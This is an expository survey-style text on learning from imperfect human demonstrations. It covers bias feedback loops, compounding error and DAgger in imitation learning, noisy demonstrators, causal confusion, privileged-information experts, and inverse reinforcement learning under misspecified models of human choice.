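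Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They had a small language model write continuations of real professional biographies, trained it on the results, and repeated this five times. An index of the gap between how well the model recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4. It had already reached 15.8 after one round, while the model's score on a general knowledge test had barely changed, so a developer who watched only the test score would have missed the increase.

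Their other results are less clear. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell to 13.5, but by then the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. Proskurina and colleagues also report growing bias when each round started from a fresh model, whereas Roe and colleagues seldom saw growth in that setting. The two teams measured different things, and Proskurina's team used a single model with half a billion parameters, so it is too early to say which result is more typical.

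Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further, arguing that the loop already makes each generation of commercial models more biased than the last. They cite several studies in which newer models did worse on tests of hidden bias. But newer models also differ from older ones in size and training method, and the studies of human influence they rely on did not track whether people's altered decisions entered a later model's training data. The loop is plausible, but so far there is better evidence for its individual steps than for the full process.

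### When models reduce human bias

People can also learn good judgement from a machine. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error was 15.0 percentage points when they worked alone and 13.5 when they worked with an accurate algorithm. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they had not simply copied it. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates by a comparable amount in the wrong direction, and they underestimated its influence. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's AI-assisted parole decisions fairer.

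The faces experiment also shows how much the bias depends on the labels. The network trained on people's judgements had a bias of 15 points. The same type of network, trained on the same arrays with the correct answers, had a bias of 1 point and was right 96% of the time. Glickman and Sharot could supply correct answers because each face had a known rank on a scale from sad to happy. A medical school has no such answers for its applicants, because it can find out how the students it admitted did but not how the people it rejected would have done.

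## Errors that the learner adds to the demonstrator's

A learner can make mistakes even when every demonstration is correct, because its own actions determine which situations it encounters next. For example, a learner might be trained to steer on recordings of a careful driver, which nearly always show the car in the middle of its lane. Sooner or later the learner steers slightly too far to the right, and the car ends up nearer the edge than the driver ever took it. The learner has few or no examples from that position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take the car further out, a problem researchers call compounding error.

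### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the total penalty for such errors can grow with the square of the horizon $H$, the number of successive actions in one run of a task. Suppose that the penalty at each step is at most 1, and let the copy's error rate, $\varepsilon$, be how often it would depart from the expert's action, averaged over the situations in the expert's own runs. A designer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing the copy on demonstrations held back from training.

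Until its first departure, the copy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert visits. The chance that the first departure comes at a particular step is therefore no greater than the copy's error rate at that step, and over the whole run these chances add up to at most $H\varepsilon$. After the departure, the copy's test results no longer tell us how it will behave. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of at most $H$. Multiplying the two gives

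$$\text{extra cost} \le H\varepsilon \times H = H^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose the learner errs once in 1,000 steps and a run has 100 steps. If each error stayed isolated, the learner would take 0.1 wrong steps per run on average. If it never recovered from its first error, it would take 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the average to 0.2 with isolated errors and to 18.8 with no recovery.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that the cost does grow this fast in some tasks. It grows more slowly in many others, such as driving, where a car that strays a little may well get back on course.

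Skilled demonstrators can make the problem worse, because they seldom get into trouble and so seldom show how to get out of it. Ross and colleagues trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-perfect planning algorithm. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy sometimes got stuck against one, because the demonstrations never included that position. More demonstrations did not help, since they showed more of the same early jumps. The same thing happened in a racing game with a track floating in space. The human demonstrator's laps were all very similar, and the copy kept falling off however many it learned from.

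### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The designer first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. The designer adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. The data soon include the positions that the policy's own actions lead to, such as standing against an obstacle.

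This changes the bound. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the copy's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the copy hands control to the expert after some number of steps. Delaying the handover by one step adds at most $u$ times the chance that the copy errs at that step. Adding up the delays over the whole run gives

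$$\text{extra cost} \le uH\varepsilon'$$

If the expert can undo any error with a loss of $u = 3$, a copy that errs once in 1,000 steps loses at most 0.3 over 100 steps. The loss now grows in proportion to the horizon $H$. But if an error cannot be undone, as when a real car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the advantage disappears.

In the racing game, the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training and never did after 15. However, the expert has to stay available and judge situations that the learner got into. That is easy for a planning algorithm but may be slow and expensive when the expert is a person.

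The planner never got stuck, and its demonstrations contained no errors. The better explanation for Mario's failure is that the designer tested the copy in the wrong situations and collected no examples of recovery. Tracing the failure to the planner would imply that it should have played worse.

### Two revisions

The quadratic bound gave behaviour cloning a reputation for failing on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that this reputation is partly undeserved.

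The older analysis bounds the error at each step and then multiplies by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead look at whole runs. The logarithmic penalties that behaviour cloning adds up over a run equal the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to all of the expert's actions in it. Training on these penalties therefore fits the run as a unit, and it limits the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in the run. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the copy's shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

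$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward that a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 recorded runs, the shortfall is about 0.14% of $R$, ignoring a constant factor, whether a run has 10 steps or 1,000.

The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the total reward does not grow with the length of the run. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon, which is still better than growing with its square. The policy must also share what it learns across steps, because learning a separate rule for each step brings back the factor of $H$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs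 did not make the copy worse. They accept that cloning is probably unstable in some practical settings, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

Their guarantee compares the learner with the expert, however badly the expert acts, so it limits the errors that the learner adds but not the ones it copies from the expert.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion for many robots. A copy can match the expert exactly when it chooses among a few buttons. But when it chooses a number, such as a steering angle, it will nearly always be slightly off, so a guarantee that depends on exact matches does not apply.

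Even in systems where the effect of any nudge shrinks exponentially over time, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is, there are tasks for which the ratio of the copy's error in use to its error on the expert's recordings provably grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a deviation of one millimetre grew by 10% at each step, it would reach about 14 metres after 100 steps.

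The proof involves two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's steering would destabilise the other system, and the demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems are stable without steering, but it would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that tries to match the expert closely will destabilise one of the two systems, and small errors will then grow.

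This result holds for any method that learns only from recordings, if the learned policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has no randomness that varies with the state. Some popular policies do not meet these conditions, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, and they did better in the researchers' simulations. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the system is unstable without the expert, no method that relies on ordinary recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

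These are worst cases, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, so exponential growth is far from universal. There are also fairly simple remedies. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that committing to several actions at a time is enough to prevent this growth when the system is stable on its own. For less stable systems, they recommend adding random disturbances during the expert's demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert corrects them. In one simulated task, this worked about as well as going back to the expert repeatedly.

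### Demonstrators who slip on long tasks

Disturbances of this kind help because the designer adds them and the expert corrects them. But the demonstrator's own slips are recorded as if they were correct. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that occasional slips on a long task can be very damaging, even though voting removes such slips in theory and long tasks need not be harder to copy.

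In their model, the learner sees a noisy expert:

$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the clean expert, $\eta$ is the chance of a slip at each step, and $\nu$ gives the probability of each slip. The earlier demonstrator with five possible actions fits this model with $\eta = 0.2$. The slips happen during the demonstration, so each one also affects the situations that follow it. The learner aims to do as well as the clean expert.

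Sriraman and colleagues first assume that the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$. Even with this advantage, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. The paper's informal summary gives the factor as $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$. In the formal theorems, this factor describes how many demonstrations suffice for a suitable form of behaviour cloning when the clean expert always takes the same action in the same situation. The lower bound applies to any method that learns from recordings alone and grows like $(1-\eta)^{-(H+1)}$. It is also multiplied by a factor proportional to $\eta$, which makes it smaller when slips are rare but does not slow its growth with the horizon.

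The difference in the exponent hardly matters. With a slip rate of 5%, the two versions give factors of 1.8 and 1.9 for a run of 10 steps, 178 and 187 for 100 steps, and more than 30,000 for 200 steps. The factor depends mainly on the number of slips per run. At one slip in 1,000 steps, it is only 1.1 for a run of 100 steps.

The proof of the lower bound uses a corridor of rooms. At each step, the right action leads to the next room, and any other action leads to a dead end for the rest of the run. Two possible experts behave identically until the last room, where they choose differently, so only runs that reach the last room help the learner tell which expert it is watching. With a slip rate of 5% and 100 rooms, a fraction $0.95^{99}$ of the runs, or about one in 160, get that far. The expert may also slip in the last room, which weakens the evidence further and accounts for the rest of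 the exponent.

This explains why the result doesn't contradict the chess study. The theorems about voting assume that the learner has plenty of data in every situation. In the corridor, the learner could easily outvote the slips in the last room if it had enough recordings from there, but slips in earlier rooms keep the demonstrators from reaching it. In chess, a player who blunders goes on playing, and the next moves still show how a person of that strength handles the new position. The chess models also had an enormous number of games to learn from. Most tasks probably fall between these two cases, depending on how much the learner can still get from a demonstration after a mistake.

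Querying the expert avoids exponential growth in the number of runs required. The learner attempts the task itself and asks the noisy expert what to do at each step, as in DAgger. The learner does not have to act on the answers, so a wrong one spoils a single label without affecting the rest of the run. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm, NAIL, whose required number of runs grows with $H^2$. They also prove that, in general, any algorithm needs a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to $H$.

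This advantage is limited on tasks of moderate length. At 100 steps, $H^2$ is 10,000, far more than 187. With a slip rate of 5%, and ignoring constants, the general guarantee for querying becomes the better of the two only at a little over 200 steps. That guarantee also worsens faster as the designer demands greater accuracy.

A stronger result applies when the expert, apart from slips, always takes the same action in a given situation. If no single slip is too common, the number of runs needed does not grow with the horizon, even when the learner doesn't know $\eta$ or $\nu$. The condition is $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$, where $\rho$ is the largest probability of any one action among the slips. This is equivalent to $1-\eta > \eta\rho$, which ensures that the right action is more common than any particular wrong one, as voting requires. Querying lets the learner collect votes in the situations where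 it needs them.

### Testing the theory

Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small language models to add 31 digits, keeping only the remainder after division by 7 and writing down the running total at each step. At each step, the expert had a 0.2 probability of writing a random digit from 0 to 6. After its first wrong digit, everything it wrote was random.

Only about 0.3% of the recordings, roughly 9,000 out of 3 million, were free of errors. Behaviour cloning failed to solve the task, while the two tested versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. When the expert made no errors, cloning learned fastest.

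Two existing methods that query the expert also failed. They sample each step from the student's probabilities, whereas NAIL always takes the most probable one. Sampling produces early errors, after which the expert's answers are useless. Sampling temperature therefore matters during training as well as in use, at least with an expert like this one.

The experiment uses the theory's most pessimistic assumption about mistakes. A person who gets one running total wrong usually keeps adding correctly from there, so every later step still demonstrates correct addition. Cloning might well have succeeded with slips like these. Even with the experiment's harsher slips, a little noise sometimes helped cloning on tasks of intermediate length, perhaps because it exposed the model to a wider range of situations.

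For a more natural test, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The expert was a language model with a billion parameters, and the student was a related model about a quarter of that size. At a sampling temperature of 1, the expert solved 60% of the test problems. To make it noisy, the researchers raised the temperature to 4. Its answers then often contained random symbols, and it solved none of the problems. The student initially solved 9%. Cloning the noisy expert's answers lowered that score, while at least one version of NAIL raised it. The main text reports this improvement for one version, and the appendix reports it for both.

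A student can learn from an expert that never gets an answer right, because raising the temperature doesn't change which word is most probable. The expert's next-word probabilities are still useful if the student supplies a sensible beginning. Its full answers contain very little useful information, because one odd word leads to another.

Some of the GSM8K results need a different explanation. Querying also far outperformed cloning when the expert was at its normal temperature, and the two best methods reached about 40%. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the student was too small to represent the expert's policy, which would violate one of Foster and colleagues' conditions. An expert at a temperature of 4 is also far noisier than any a designer would choose. The theorem is solid, but these experiments don't show how much ordinary human slips harm the copying of long tasks.

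When slips cause such a failure, the demonstrator is part of the explanation, since an expert who made no slips would have been easy to copy. But the same person, slipping at the same rate, may be a good source of answers to a learner's queries. The harm from slips therefore depends heavily on how the designer collects the data.

### Learning from the wrong cue

Drift starts with a small inaccuracy, but a learner can also fail when it predicts the expert's actions very well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can predict most braking from the light alone. When that policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, and the policy brakes only if the light is on, so it may never brake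 for a pedestrian. Masking the dashboard forces the policy to rely on the view of the road.

The light is one of many signs of what the driver did a moment ago, and recent actions usually predict the next one very well. If a driver changes what their feet are doing once in every 50 frames of video, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time, even though it never reacts to anything.

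To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations of several simulated tasks. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. The policies with this extra information performed worse, and either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better in demonstrations held back from training, but played worse.

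De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's results from a realistic driving simulation. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but it drove little more than half as far and needed an average of 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the other policy. It also had about twice as many collisions, although those figures varied widely. De Haan and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of causal confusion. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the paired experiments are more convincing because the researchers added the misleading cue themselves.

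The light is off when the driver starts to brake, so a policy that relies on it gets that moment wrong every time. A large enough dataset should eventually reveal that the light is the wrong cue, but these moments are such a tiny share of the recording that the penalty for missing them is easy to overlook in an average.

Querying the expert is a more direct solution, because the copy's own runs include moments when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is still off. De Haan and colleagues' method needs far fewer queries than DAgger. It trains a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs. It then finds the right subset either by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions, or by trying the subsets out and comparing the rewards.

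Covering the light fixes the problem, but replacing the driver with a better one does not, because the copy still learns to follow the light. The cause therefore lies in the designer's choice of inputs, and inspecting the driver's actions would not reveal it. Testing on more recordings from the same driver would not reveal it either, and the confused policy might even score better on such a test. To find the fault, the designer has to let the copy drive, in simulation or under supervision.

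### Copying an expert who sees more

Policies can also fail because they see too little. When the expert acts on information that the learner lacks, imitation averages over whatever the learner can't see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, state this as a formula. If $S$ is the full situation, $f(S)$ is the part of it that the learner observes, and $o$ is a particular observation, then the best possible imitation is

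$$\pi(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

When several situations look the same to the learner, it takes each action as often as the expert does on average across those situations.

The average can be terrible even when the expert is perfect. Weihs and colleagues imagine a row of doors. The first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. One of the others, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest hides a penalty of 2. The expert knows which door is best and opens it every time. The learner sees only that the expert opens one of the unlocked doors, each equally often, and so it picks one at random. With $N$ doors, its average reward is

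$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}$$

or about −1.6 with ten doors. A learner without the expert's knowledge would do better to work out the combination and collect 1 each time, but the expert never touches the lock. Lowering the sampling temperature does not help, because no unlocked door is more popular than another.

The example also shows that an expert who already knows the answer never demonstrates how to find it. In another of the paper's examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. A copy that can see only one step ahead moves left or right at random at each step until it sees an end. If each end is 10 steps away, the copy takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there would take an average of 19.

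In a milder case, a driver stops at a green light for a police officer whom the recording doesn't show. The learner will then stop at some green lights for no reason, and will sometimes drive on when an officer has raised a hand.

More demonstrations do not solve this problem, and neither does DAgger, because the expert still answers queries using the extra knowledge, and the answers average out as before. The designer has to give the learner more information, give the expert less, or train the learner partly on something other than imitation. Weihs and colleagues took the last approach, with a method that copies the expert only in situations where the learner could in principle reproduce the expert's choice and relies on rewards from trial and error elsewhere.

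Even so, engineers often deliberately train learners to copy experts with privileged information, because it is faster than trial and error and frequently works. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studied when copying works, using a mathematical model and simulated walking robots. When the world responds predictably to actions, the learner can often infer what it cannot see from earlier observations, and copying is about as good as learning from rewards. When the response is partly random, some error can be impossible to remove. In the simulations, copying became less competitive with learning from rewards as the researchers added more randomness to the robots' movements.

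Song and colleagues also found that the best performer is not always the best expert to copy. Experts trained with extra randomness in their movements sometimes produced better copies than experts trained for the actual task. A designer who hires the most skilled demonstrators and gives them the best view may therefore end up with a worse policy.

When a demonstrator responds to something the machine can't perceive, such as an officer's hand signals, the same action is right for the demonstrator and unjustified for the machine, so asking whether the demonstrator made a mistake doesn't help. The demonstrator could warn the designer about relying on hand signals, but only if somebody explained what the machine could perceive. The designer knows which sensors the machine has and can find out what information the demonstrators were using.

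## Inferring a demonstrator's aims from flawed behaviour

If a machine could infer what its demonstrators were trying to achieve, it would not have to repeat their mistakes. It could choose its own actions to reach the goal, and might avoid even the errors that most demonstrators make, which voting cannot remove. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer people's aims, in the form of a reward function, from their behaviour. But it has to assume something about how people's choices depend on their aims, and mistakes are choices that fail to serve those aims.

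### Treating bad choices as noise

If a learner assumes that people always choose perfectly, it has to explain every wrong turn as something the driver wanted. Most methods allow for error by using the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing well from then on. The constant $\beta$ describes how reliably the person chooses. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that choices are random when $\beta$ is zero and approach perfection as $\beta$ grows. The formula is the same as the one for sampling temperature, with $\beta$ in place of $1/T$. Under this model, people sometimes take bad actions, but less often when they would lose more reward, and the learner treats these actions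 as noise.

Suppose that a commuter takes route A on 80% of mornings and route B on the rest. The model implies that

$$\beta\,[Q(A) - Q(B)] = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

With $\beta = 1$, the learner infers that A's reward is higher by 1.39. A planner that maximises this reward takes A every morning, and would do so however small the difference.

If the commuter took B only by mistake, the planner has filtered the mistake out. But B may be the better route, and the commuter may take A from habit and remember B one morning in five. In that case the planner has increased the bad choice from 80% of mornings to 100%, as a copy does when it always takes the most common action. The records are identical in both cases. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help. A value of 2, for example, halves A's inferred advantage to 0.69, but the planner still always takes A.

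Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this limit is general. With unlimited data, a learner that uses the noisy-choice model is guaranteed to find the best actions only if the demonstrator's most likely action in every situation is the best one. Voting requires the same condition. A learner that assumes perfect choice is much more fragile, and they found no kind of deviation from that assumption under which it keeps such a guarantee.

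The theorem concerns cases where some reward function fits the behaviour exactly. A designer can infer more from the data by allowing only simple reward functions, which cannot fit every pattern of behaviour. Suppose B saves the commuter five minutes, and the commuter makes a second trip equally often, on which the quicker route also saves five minutes and they take it 95% of the time. If the designer assumes that the commuter cares only about time, the learner must fit both trips with a single value for five minutes saved. The commuter takes the quicker route on 57.5% of all trips, so with $\beta = 1$ the best fit is $\ln(0.575/0.425)$, or about 0.30. This is positive, so the planner takes the quicker route on both trips and does not copy the commuter's habit of taking A. But if the commuter takes A for the view, the designer's assumption has made the learner miss a real preference.

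### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) generalised this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Behaviour depends on two unknowns, what a person wants and how they turn wants into choices. For any set of wants, some way of choosing would produce the observed behaviour. The commuter may like A and choose fairly well, may dislike A and tend to choose what they dislike, or may have no preference and follow a rule of taking A four times in five. All three explanations fit perfectly, and would still fit however many mornings we recorded, but a planner would have to act differently under each.

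Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd one, that the commuter seeks out what they hate. We can turn a sensible chooser into a perverse one just by reversing the sign of the reward and making the person minimise it, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. A realistic account of human psychology, with all its biases, is probably more complicated than either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, summarise the result as showing that a learner cannot recover both the reward function and the way of choosing from one dataset merely by favouring simple combinations.

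Preferences can still be inferred. People infer one another's aims all the time, using assumptions they seldom notice. If we assume that commuters do not generally seek out what they dislike, we can rule out the perverse explanation. If we also assume that people who say "I meant to take the other road" usually mean it, we can start to separate slips from habits. The recorded choices support neither assumption, but few people would dispute them.

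It is less clear how much such assumptions achieve in practice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions an earlier project in which researchers tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

Another kind of ambiguity is easier to resolve. A driver who slows down outside a school may be doing so for the children or for the speed camera, and we could find out which by watching the same driver at a school without a camera. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite proofs that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity. Their method lets the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next.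 The learner first tries each available environment in turn, then requests the one it expects to learn most from. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn an equally useful reward function.

However, Villin and colleagues assume that the expert follows the noisy-choice model with a known $\beta$. If the expert does worse than the model predicts, their guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to the shortfall. Varied environments therefore help a learner that already has a roughly correct model of the expert, but a driver who always brakes too late would give misleading evidence at every school.

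### Building known biases into the model

If a designer knows how people go wrong, they can build a learner that accounts for those mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents*. Their learner compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases by how likely each makes the observed behaviour.

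Hyperbolic discounting can model temptation by treating a reward of $u$ at a delay of $d$ as if it felt worth $u/(1+kd)$. Suppose $k = 1$, with $d$ in minutes, and someone values lunch at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. When they set out, the café is five minutes away and lunch there feels worth 1.67, while a doughnut shop on the way is three minutes away and a doughnut feels worth 1.5, so they head for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and lunch at the café, now two minutes away, feels worth only 3.3, so they go into the shop.

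A learner with the noisy-choice model would take this as evidence that the person prefers doughnuts. Under the richer model, the person could instead have wanted to go to the café and given in to temptation on the way. That explanation is more plausible if they ignored a nearer doughnut shop in the other direction. An assistant that accepted it might suggest a route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues also showed such choices to people, who attributed them to similar biases.

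Mistakes can make a person's aims easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so the learner's inference can't be checked against it. The learner knew exactly how each simulated person went wrong. For seven of the eight kinds, it inferred the reward function better at some degree of irrationality than it did from perfectly rational people.

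Flawed behaviour can reveal more about people's preferences than rational behaviour, because rational people often do the same thing whatever they want. A perfectly rational commuter takes route A every morning whether it is slightly better than route B or far better. A noisy commuter takes the better route more often the larger its advantage. If that advantage equals the log-odds of choosing A, it is 1.39 for a commuter who takes A 80% of the time and 4.6 for one who takes it 99% of the time. In a simulated driving task with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner could infer almost nothing about which set they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. They drove worse, but their behaviour gave the learner about half of the information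 it needed to identify their preferences.

This offers a way to filter out an error that most demonstrators share. If a learner knows that drivers brake late because they underestimate stopping distances, it can infer that they want to avoid a collision, and brake earlier than they do. But the learner has to know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes ended up further from the truth than its initial guess. In many cases it did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

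A learner can also misjudge which options a person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

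In most of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, such mistakes did not change what the robot did next, but a few were very harmful. The worst cases arose when the robot and the person each considered options that the other did not, and the person had never considered the best option. The robot could then learn the opposite of what the person wanted. In one example, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a goal, so they had to cross some lava to get there. The robot assumed they had also considered and rejected a route that stayed off the lava and never reached the goal.

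### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human choice will be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. One of their examples is the discount rate $\gamma$, which describes how much a person values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. At a rate of 0.9, a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9 now.

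A reward function might assign a reward of 900 for reaching a certain junction and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount rate of 0.9, the two cancel exactly and have no effect on behaviour, so a learner that assumes this rate cannot rule them out. If the person's rate is really 0.91, the later penalty is worth 910 to them, and each visit to the junction appears to carry a net penalty of 10. This could outweigh everything else in the reward function. Scaling up both amounts would increase this discrepancy without limit.

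Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1. Even if the assumed discount rate is only slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they describe as very large. They had presumed in their earlier paper that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct result, so this was a surprise. They proved the same for mistakes about how actions change the world. An incorrect $\beta$ is harmless because it rescales the rewards without changing the order of the policies.

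The damage depends on how the designer uses the reward function. A planner that makes the same mistake about the discount rate, in the same environment, will still take the demonstrator's usual actions, because the odd rewards cancel out in its calculations too. It may go wrong if someone corrects the rate or moves the system to a new environment. Such reuse is a large part of the reason to infer a reward function instead of copying the behaviour.

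Skalse and Abate also proved that, under very general conditions, even a tiny inaccuracy in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in what the learner infers. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure of error ignores how strongly people feel. A commuter who takes A on 50.1% of mornings and one who takes it on 49.9% have opposite preferences, and a learner could easily confuse them. The measure counts that mistake as a complete reversal, although neither commuter has much to lose from it.

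Hong and colleagues had already found a negative result and a positive one. The negative result concerns tasks in which actions are numbers, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any assumed model of human choice, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver might steer normally except for being unusually likely to choose exactly 3.127 degrees, the recorded angle. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

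Their good news is a bound that holds under stronger assumptions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the numbers that define the inferred reward function, $\tilde\theta$, and the true ones, $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's action probabilities, $\tilde\pi$, are from the person's, $\pi^*$, in the situations the person visits. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward function. The constant $c$ comes from the main assumption, roughly that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this assumption,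 even though it sounds reasonable.

They then tested the relationship in simulated navigation tasks and in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how someone flew. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and used it to represent human behaviour. They gave the learner a series of models of the player, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation policy. As the model came closer to the players' behaviour, the error in the inferred position fell. They saw no sign that a small error in the model could cause a disastrous error in the inferred reward.

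This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two respects. The learner had only one number to infer, and the best model in the series was the same policy that stood in for the players. Skalse and Abate also object to the theory, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing a person's preferences, and two reward functions with tiny values can be numerically close yet represent opposite preferences. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real data seldom provide.

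That assumption explains most of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the harm from an incorrect discount rate, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that no such limit exists. The offsetting rewards at the junction are possible only if the reward function can take almost any form. If the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, the reward function cannot include them. A slightly wrong model is therefore much less risky for a designer who assumes a simple reward function, provided that the true aims are that simple.

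### Making worse examples on purpose

Judging which of two attempts is better is often easier than giving a good demonstration. The learner can also use such rankings to work out what to avoid. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that, for reward functions built from a fixed list of features, each randomly chosen comparison halves the range of possible reward functions on average. Ten comparisons would therefore remove about 99.9% of that range. Useful comparisons are not random, and people find ranking tedious, so Brown and colleagues looked for a way to produce rankings without asking anyone.

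Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), first trains a policy by behaviour cloning. It then makes the policy worse on purpose by replacing some of its actions with random ones, and records runs at several levels of noise. It assumes that runs with less noise are better. Next, it trains a reward function $\hat R$ to agree with this ranking, using the noisy-choice formula for whole runs:

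$$P(\text{run } j \text{ is better than run } i) = \frac{\exp \hat R(j)}{\exp \hat R(i) + \exp \hat R(j)}$$

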